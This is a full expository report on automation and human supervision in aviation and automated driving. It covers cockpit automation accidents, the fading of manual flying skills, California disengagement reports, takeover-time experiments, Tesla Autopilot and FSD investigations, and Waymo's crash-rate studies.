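To examine what still goes wrong, the working group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, mostly from 1996 to 2009, along with 734 voluntary reports from pilots and controllers. It also had data that trained observers collected on 9,155 ordinary flights. It chose accidents that involved how crews control an aircraft's path, including their use of autopilots, so its percentages don't apply to accidents in general.

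Mistakes in flying by hand were a factor in more than 60% of the accidents. Some crews responded wrongly to a stall. Others did not take control after the autopilot or automatic throttle switched off, in some cases because they hadn't noticed. In more than half of the accidents, investigators found that the pilots were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over. In about a quarter, the pilots had trusted the automation too much.

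The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how a handover can go wrong. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when its airspeed readings began to disagree and the autopilot disconnected. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* recounts that the crew did not recognise that they had left their flight path and stalled. All 228 people on board died. The A330 has envelope protection, but its computers need reliable airspeed readings to prevent a stall, so the crew lost that protection along with the autopilot. The accident happened before the fourth generation's ten years without a fatal loss of control.

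The working group's figures for mode errors don't agree. Its main text lists mode selection errors as a factor in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26, but according to its appendix, reviewers identified only two. The group suggests that accident investigators may lack the data to detect such errors. The observers on ordinary flights provide better evidence that mode errors are common. When observers rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal during the climb or the descent and landing, the crew's handling of modes had contributed to the rating more than 40% of the time.

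Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed just short of the runway in San Francisco in 2013 after its automatic throttle stopped holding the airspeed. The accident happened too late to be included in the review. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not properly understand the automation, let the aircraft slow down through poor monitoring, and then failed to abandon the landing correctly. The misunderstanding led to a monitoring error and a handling error, and an investigator could reasonably classify the accident under any of the three.

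Pilots also make mistakes when they program the flight management computer. They mistype a waypoint, put a number in the wrong field, or fail to update the route after a late change of runway. Some instructions can cause errors even when the pilot is careful. One airline told the working group that one type of computer could not handle a simple requirement to be at a certain height by a certain point. Pilots could enter it in the usual way and it would look right, but the computer's guidance would be wrong.

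Each pilot is supposed to check what the other has entered. The observers found that skipping the check rarely affected the flight, because the systems are so reliable. A busy crew therefore learns that checking seldom makes a difference, and one airline described the result as a "lack of suspicion". Laboratory experiments produce the same complacency within half an hour, but on real flights it can build up over years.

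The two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, started with a design error that Boeing's engineers had years to prevent. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading. The software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots, who had only minutes to diagnose the fault, tried to raise it. The crashes killed 346 people.

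### Flights that pilots rescue

In 2005, the crew of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 recovered from a similar fault. A software error let the aircraft's computers use readings from an accelerometer they had already identified as faulty, and it went out of control north-west of Perth. The manuals gave no specific instructions for this. The working group cites the flight as a case of pilots relying on their own knowledge and skill where no checklist exists.

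According to the group, only one flight in ten goes as the crew originally planned and programmed it, so crews often have to adapt. Observers recorded an equipment malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights. Malfunctions were a factor in more than half of the 20 major incidents but only 15% of the 26 accidents. The group regards the incidents as cases in which the pilots dealt with the problem successfully.

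These numbers don't measure how many accidents pilots prevent. Most malfunctions are minor, and an autopilot could have handled many of the changes of plan. The group complains that safety data describe failures and hardly ever record successes. But the rescues are a reason to doubt that removing the pilots would prevent the remaining accidents. Without pilots, there would have been nobody to fix the Malaysia Airlines fault, or to choose the Hudson over an airport that flight 1549 might not have reached.

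### Which flying skills fade

Pilots can rescue a flight only if they keep skills they seldom use. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flying time, though they have no industry-wide data to confirm it. The figure comes from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of how the FAA oversees pilot training.

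In 2014 Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills suffer. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and gave them progressively less help. The pilots began with full automation, then steered by hand with the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Finally they had to work everything out from the basic instruments. The researchers recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

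The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning held up well. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that this was true even of pilots who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, and some struggled to recognise that an instrument had failed. With everything switched off, a pilot has to maintain a mental picture of where the aircraft is and where it should go next. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work", and that problems with it worried the researchers more.

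The result supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected people who monitor a machine to lose their sense of when and how hard to act, and these pilots mostly kept it. Her worries about diagnosing faults and keeping a working picture of the process look better founded. Air France 447 fits this pattern, since the crew's most serious failure was that they did not recognise the stall.

Other evidence suggests that hand control suffers too. In a 2010 study by Michael Gillen, which the Office of Inspector General summarises, 30 experienced US airline pilots flew standard manoeuvres using only basic instruments. Meeting FAA standards required a score of 4 out of 5, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns, which require a pilot to keep track of position, to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% had said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, so they may have overestimated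 their skill.

Both studies were small, and neither followed pilots from before they began using automation. They show which skills were weak, but not how much of the weakness automation caused.

Observers' records of ordinary flights show that pilots also perform badly at a manoeuvre they rarely need. When an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise badly placed for landing, the crew should normally climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around. The working group found that crews did this on only 3% of such approaches, and that 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most of the crews who carried on landed safely, and 87% of the approaches ended in a landing within all limits. Continuing may therefore have seemed safer to many of them, but the rules are meant for the approaches where going around is safer.

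### What regulators have required since

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In November it issued a rule requiring airlines to add specific manual exercises to their simulator training by 2019. Pilots have to fly arrivals and departures by hand, recover from stalls and bounced landings, and cope with unreliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 faced.

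The inspector general's auditors found in 2016 that two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. None of the nine specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand in their initial simulator training, and only five of the 19 training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. One pilot who tests others for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded.

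Simulator exercises are also predictable, and more hours won't fix that. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the predictable form that airlines use for training and in a less predictable one. It found that what pilots learn from the scripted version may not carry over well to real flights. A pilot who knows that a stall is coming gets no practice at working out what is happening, the skill that seems most likely to fade.

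In 2016, the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, recommended that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying in normal service, so that pilots would expect to use them (*Recommendation 16-10*). The FAA adopted the recommendation in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that does not have the force of law. The circular holds each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, including in an emergency. It treats automation as one tool among several, so the crew always remains responsible for the aircraft's path.

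*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Europe's aviation regulator is preparing for more automation by moving towards specific requirements for AI systems.

In October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for approving an automated take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it would be the first on a commercial passenger jet. The system could prevent some known human errors, such as raising the nose too early or too far on take-off, which pilots did in some of the accidents that the working group reviewed. But take-off is one of the few parts of a flight that pilots still normally fly by hand, so the system would take away some of their remaining practice.

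## Can people take control back in time? Disengagement and takeover in cars

Pilots often have minutes to work out what has gone wrong when an autopilot disconnects at cruising altitude, but a driver in traffic may have a few seconds. Evidence on whether drivers can take control in time comes mainly from experiments in driving simulators and from California, where companies have had to report since 2014 how often test drivers took over from automated cars.

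### What California's records contain

A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system itself switches off automated driving during a trip. Until 2026, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report disengagements once a year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited these reports to cases in which the technology detected a failure or safety required the test driver to take control at once. Each record gave the type of road, who or what switched the system off (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a plain description of the cause. Companies also reported how many miles each car had driven itself each month.

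The reporting requirement applied to anyone with a testing permit, whether or not a person sat in the driver's seat. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies did not have to report on systems below Level 3, which leaves out BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD, or on services running under a separate deployment permit. The records therefore mostly describe unfinished cars with trained test drivers. They are better evidence about human supervision than about copying human driving, because the cars mix engineered and learned software and the records rarely show whether the part that failed had learned from people.

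Test cars drove about 4.5 million miles in California in the year to November 2024, 3.9 million of them with a safety driver, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). The next year's total was more than nine million. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, analysed the 8,216 disengagements that companies reported in 2022 and the 6,562 they reported in 2023. Drivers started about 89% of them in 2022 and 84% in 2023, and the system started nearly all the rest.

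Drivers and systems tend to end automated driving for different reasons. A system switches itself off when it detects a fault, such as a bad sensor reading, a lost connection or a problem with its map. A driver may take over because they dislike how the car is approaching roadworks, or because they feel uncomfortable. Many takeovers in 2022 and 2023 were precautionary, because companies had told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt.

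Khan and colleagues attributed 24% of all disengagements, counting both kinds together, to wrong predictions, mostly about what other road users would do. Another 21% came from poor planning of the car's own path, 17% from failures to perceive the surroundings correctly, and 17% from hardware, software and other system problems. These percentages partly reflect Apple's software and choice of words, because Apple alone filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Companies also reused descriptions so often that only about 4% of the reports contained a distinct one, which makes the percentages less informative.

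An earlier analysis, which Khan and colleagues summarise, had the same problem on a larger scale. It started with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, but two companies had filed about 147,000 of them and had described every driver's intervention as "operator takeover". After excluding these and some others, the researchers studied the remaining 5,731, 75% of which drivers had started.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

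A company's miles driven per disengagement can fall even if its software hasn't got worse, though people often treat the figure as a safety score. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, a company developing robotaxis, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the figure could also have fallen because the company moved to harder streets, hired more cautious drivers or changed what it reported.

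Companies have had a lot of freedom in choosing which disengagements to report. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and leaves out the cases where nothing bad would have happened. In the first reporting period, Google, whose project later became Waymo, reported about one disengagement per 1,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz reported 980. Google's cars are unlikely to have been nearly 900 times safer. The DMV warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

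A less attentive driver can also improve the score. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each car makes 20 errors that would cause a collision if nobody intervened. The first company's driver watches closely. She takes over 100 times, catching 19 of the errors and intervening unnecessarily 81 times. The second company's driver often looks elsewhere. He takes over 40 times, catching 15 errors and intervening unnecessarily 25 times.

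| | Attentive driver | Less attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors caught | 19 | 15 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 81 | 25 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 40 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Collisions | 1 | 5 |

The second company's score is two and a half times better, although its car has had five times as many collisions. The disengagement count rises with the errors that the driver catches, but the harm comes from those the driver misses. A missed error that happens to end harmlessly is not recorded.

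Reviewing each takeover can separate the serious ones from the rest, which a plain count cannot do. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a van with open-source automated driving software for 236 km in ordinary traffic and recorded 30 disengagements. An expert then reviewed each log. In six cases, the van had been driving safely and legally and the driver had been overcautious. In two others, the link to the van's controls failed while it was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. The van also got stuck behind parked vehicles, which was a nuisance but not a danger. Because the review began with the takeovers, it could not find errors that the driver had missed.

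Researchers have criticised the reports for years. In *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader studied what triggered disengagements and how far cars drove between failures, and found several shortcomings in the rules. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that reported disengagements had declined even as the cars drove further. The decline may well reflect better technology, but the paper concluded that inconsistent reporting made this uncertain.

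### California's new rules

The California DMV eventually dropped disengagement reports under rules it adopted in April 2026, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave it little information about safety. Companies had lobbied for the change, partly to avoid the work of reporting harmless events.

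California DMV's *Order to Adopt* now requires companies to file monthly reports of every time a test driver took over because of a system failure, starting 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies must include these failures whatever a simulation predicts, so they can no longer filter the list as Waymo did. They must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, a measure that doesn't depend on how alert or cautious the test driver is.

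The new rules may leave some disengagements unreported, however. They define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. One study of the 2021 reports, which Khan and colleagues summarise, attributed only 14% of disengagements to faults. In 69%, the system had worked as built but wasn't good enough for the situation. The definition also mentions degraded performance, so what companies must report depends largely on how the DMV interprets it. On a narrow reading, they could leave out most of the occasions when a driver corrected the system. For example, a car that had learned to roll through stop signs by copying people would arguably not be malfunctioning.

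### How fast test drivers reacted

In the early disengagement reports, but not the later ones, companies had to state how long the driver took to regain control, as *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) used the reports for September 2014 to November 2015, when Google drove 92% of the miles. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. After a system failure, drivers at both companies took about 0.83 seconds on average.

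That is about as long as drivers take to brake in an ordinary test car, which suggests that an alert person can take over very quickly. But the figure counts only the time after the car warned the driver, so it leaves out the time a person needs to notice a problem the car has missed. The drivers had also gone through rigorous training, and watching the car was their job.

Reaction times lengthened slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attributed to growing trust. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Drivers also took over by choice more often in months when the system switched itself off more often, and Dixit and colleagues again suggested trust as the reason. Harder roads or a poor software update could have made both events more frequent without any change in trust.

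The same reports contain some of the best evidence that supervisors prevent harm. Google simulated the 69 cases in which its drivers had taken over for safety, and found that 13 would have ended in a collision if they hadn't. The drivers therefore probably prevented about one collision per 33,000 miles. However, the car was a prototype from a decade ago, and the simulations can't show what the drivers missed.

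### Takeover experiments

Most people who use automated cars are not trained test drivers, and they may be looking at something else when they need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time, the interval between a warning or the appearance of a hazard and the driver's first braking, steering or button press, averaged 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 280 feet in that time.

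The next table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Condition | Change in takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Using a hand-held device | +1.33 |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 |
| Having more time before the collision or the system's limit | +1.35 |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | −1.00 |
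| Getting a request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Hearing the request, compared with only seeing it | −1.41 |

The last figure rests on five or fewer studies. Holding a device delays takeover, but the size of the delay is also uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results and adjusted for other differences between the experiments, holding a device added only about half a second. Part of the delay is the time a driver needs to put the device down and move a hand back to the wheel.

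Urgency affects takeover time because drivers don't always take over as fast as they can. Given more time, they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A slow takeover may therefore be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should give drivers more time instead of trying to make them faster.

The effect of practice is more worrying. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had done one shortly before. A driver whose car hands back control once a year gets no such practice, and may respond more like participants did on their slower first attempt. Bainbridge raised the same problem for operators who have nothing to do until something goes wrong.

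Averages are also a poor guide to the rare driver who doesn't respond. If 999 drivers take 2.7 seconds and one, who is asleep, takes a minute, the average rises to only 2.76 seconds. Some participants never reacted, and the studies left them out of their averages. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody could get hurt. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to say how many seconds would be safe. Two earlier reviews they cite suggested that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and that ten is probably adequate.

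### Having control without understanding the scene

In these experiments, a driver who grabs the wheel counts as having taken over, even if steering is the wrong response. Some researchers record a takeover once the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. At that point the driver may not yet know which lane is clear, how fast the traffic behind is approaching or why the system disengaged. Several studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

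Another simulator study, *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, found that more than three-quarters of the drivers responded to a failure by accelerating and steering instead of braking. A third of those drivers believed afterwards that they had braked. If only reaction time had been measured, many of these responses could have counted as prompt takeovers. Half of the participants said they hadn't seen the visual warning on the central console, though a sound had accompanied it.

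The experiments mostly measure what happens after a takeover request, so they are much less informative about how many unannounced errors a supervisor catches. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions with no request. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio also got no request, and he did not react even though he had far longer than the average takeover time.

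These results don't depend on whether the car learned from people. But a car that copies people may be more likely to fail without issuing a takeover request, since it can treat a mistake many people make as normal driving.

### Attention over weeks of use

Drivers of cars with partial automation have to keep watching the road, so their attention matters more than their reflexes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 volunteers for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn to something else, such as a phone. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

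Ten drivers are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and drivers may choose to use the system where the road is easy. Still, the change over the month is what one would expect if drivers were becoming complacent.

Carmakers use driver monitoring to try to prevent drivers from disengaging. The older method measures small forces on the steering wheel, and the newer one uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and may eventually slow down or switch off the automation.

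Such alerts change how people behave. In a second IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The car gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention, and they typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. As the weeks passed, fewer of the warnings escalated. But a nudge shows only that the driver noticed the warning, so people may have learned to keep the warnings from escalating without watching the road any more closely.

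Nudging the steering wheel is less likely to fool a system that monitors the driver with a camera. In 2022, the American Automobile Association found that camera-based systems warned drivers sooner than systems that monitored the steering wheel, although testers could fool both. A camera's usefulness also depends on the rules engineers write for it, as the San Antonio crash showed. When the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it judged 11 poor and only one acceptable. Even a well-designed camera can't detect whether a driver looking at a stopped car has understood that their own car won't brake for it.

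People driving unaided have the same weakness. Khan and colleagues cite a sample of 1,183 US crashes from the early 1990s. The main cause of about 44% of them was a failure of recognition, such as inattention or looking without seeing.

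## Does a supervising driver make automated cars safer? The crash records

Inattentive people cause crashes both when driving and when supervising, so we need to compare how often each arrangement ends in a crash. Partial automation, unlike driverless operation, keeps a driver in the seat to catch the machine's mistakes. If supervising drivers catch most of those mistakes and add few of their own, cars with partial automation should crash clearly less often than similar cars without it. Researchers funded by US insurers have looked for this difference and found little sign of it.

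### Emergency braking and partial automation

An IIHS study, *Convenience or safety system* (2024), examined police-reported crashes of model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. Some had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking or a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane. Others also had partial automation, which Nissan calls ProPILOT Assist and BMW calls Driving Assistant Plus. Both systems are mainly engineered rather than trained to imitate human drivers, so the study is about the effect of supervision, not imitation.

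Features that leave the person driving were linked to lower crash rates. According to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*, the rate of front-to-rear crashes was 49% lower for Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of the IIHS, analysed insurance claims for BMWs and Minis and found smaller gains. According to the driver safety company eDriving, claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower for cars with collision warnings and emergency braking, and 25% lower for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction in the BMWs and Minis or in the Nissans.

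The IIHS study found no significant benefit from BMW's partial automation either. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often on highways, where drivers are meant to use it. But they also crashed less often on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom switch it on. Something else, such as the kind of person who buys the better-equipped car, probably explains at least part of the difference. In an earlier bulletin, HLDI had interpreted the Nissan insurance claims as early evidence that the system was preventing crashes.

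When IIHS (2024) announced the results, its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". That comparison is a little stronger than the evidence allows. Insurance claims don't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Suppose drivers use partial automation for a fifth of their miles and it prevents a fifth of the crashes they would have had in those miles. Their total crashes would fall by only 4%, which a study could easily miss. The studies make a large benefit unlikely, but they could have missed a small benefit or a small harm.

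### Crashes under Autopilot

Crash rates don't show what supervising drivers were doing when they crashed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) comes closer to showing this. It reviews 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. Autopilot in those years used trained software to recognise its surroundings, but followed driving rules written by engineers.

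In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 cases and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. Where NHTSA could tell how the driver responded, 82% had either not braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

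Another 111 crashes seem to have begun when the automatic steering switched off without the driver noticing. A firm enough push on the steering wheel turned it off but left the cruise control on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied most closely, the crash came less than five seconds later. Pilots make similar mistakes when an autopilot changes mode. Other carmakers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves, so Tesla's engineers could have avoided this problem.

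NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings and controls, and NHTSA later began investigating whether the remedy was adequate.

The review is good evidence that supervising drivers miss hazards they had time to avoid. It can't show how often they catch hazards, because when a driver brakes in time there is no crash to review. It also doesn't show that the same drivers would have crashed less without Autopilot.

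### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

FSD relies much more on imitation, at least since version 12. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covered about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports involve several versions of FSD, so not all of them concern the software that relies on imitation.

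Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of them, the car had stopped fully before it set off again. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes, some with little notice to the driver.

A driver who watches a car stop properly at a red light has little reason to expect it to move off before the light changes. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres prevent drivers from supervising it. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. If attentive drivers often couldn't have, better driver monitoring won't solve the problem.

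NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to supply part of its answers. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported in June that the investigation was still open, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation to an engineering analysis, the last step before it can demand a recall. The investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. FSD relies only on cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

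NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that the drivers didn't know they needed to intervene. Glare can blind the driver as well as the car, so both may fail together. Drivers who see badly usually know it and slow down, but they may not if they trust the car to see for them.

Fatal crashes have continued, though the public can learn little about them. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two cases from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. Federal reports suggest that a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of each impact, but much of the other information is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem for November.

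### Tesla's own comparison

Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Tesla arrived at this by comparing only those FSD crashes in which an airbag deployed with all crashes nationwide, including minor ones.

According to NHTSA's Autopilot review, airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. At that rate, Tesla's method would make FSD look more than five times safer than average even if its crash record matched the American average. Correcting for this alone would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 1.8 times.

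Reuters also objected that Tesla compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. Part of any remaining advantage may therefore come from emergency braking, which the car has even with FSD off. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and can take over when a road looks difficult, so some of the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving.

Tesla's crash count is also incomplete. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through these reports. In the visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in its data that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

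Tesla has used similar figures in Europe. A Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, an estimate based on the assumption that every vehicle in the United States was a Tesla using FSD. In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims. Tesla's comparison doesn't establish that FSD is safer than people driving similar cars on similar roads, though it may be.

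### Two ways for a supervisor to fail

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the 2018 crash of Uber's test car in Tempe, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. But before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice that the operator had stopped watching the road.

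Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking turned on, in 20 versions that varied how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. This simple engineered safeguard would probably have done better than the supervisor who replaced it.

In the second crash, the supervisor wrongly intervened. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD engaged was approaching a junction on a residential street in Katy, Texas, where it had to turn right. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car reached more than 70 mph where the limit was 30, went straight on into a house, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside.

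The driver had told police the car was driving itself. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that he was arrested for manslaughter on 1 July and had not entered a plea by mid-July. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said the accelerator stayed down after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

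Drivers pressed the wrong pedal long before cars were automated, so the Katy crash may not be an error that automation created. It could equally be a bad handover, if the driver was reacting to something the car did. In terms of total harm, it belongs with crashes in which a supervisor intervenes and makes things worse. A count of crashes "with FSD engaged" would group it with crashes in which the car ran a red light by itself.

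Better monitoring might have prevented the Tempe crash, but it would not stop a driver from pressing the wrong pedal. The remedy for that is to limit what the driver can do, for example by blocking full acceleration towards a wall. Removing the driver would prevent both kinds of failure but leave nobody in the car to correct the machine, so it makes sense only if the machine rarely needs correcting.

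### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo provides most of the evidence on driverless operation, though its cars only partly imitate people.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and compared its crash rates with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. They also split the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse.

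Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police records. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo had nine and two. They also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern safety features, which addresses the objection Reuters raised about Tesla's figures.

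Researchers from outside the company have reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 the IIHS published *Rise of the Machines*, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) from GHSA, which represents state road safety offices. The table lists these results, with 95% confidence intervals for the first two.

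| Source | Outcome | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | People on similar roads | 96% (87–99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | People on similar roads | 91% (76–98%) |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Property damage claims | All insured drivers in the area | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Injury claims | All insured drivers in the area | 92% |
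| Di Lillo and colleagues | Property damage claims | Drivers of recent cars | 86% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Injury claims | Drivers of recent cars | 90% |
| IIHS | Police-reportable crashes | Human drivers | 68% |

The IIHS figure is probably lower because it includes minor crashes, many of which another driver can cause by running into a Waymo car. Liability claims mostly leave these out.

One possible weakness is that Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to account for crashes never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, a 96% reduction would become 94%, so the adjustment can't explain the result. The airbag comparison doesn't need it, because crashes that set off an airbag seldom go unreported.

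Death rates are harder to compare. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average human driving would produce less than one death on average. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated car safety, has argued for years that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show that it causes fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matched human drivers. Waymo's large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but a rare kind of failure that kills several people at once could still make its death rate higher than that of human drivers.

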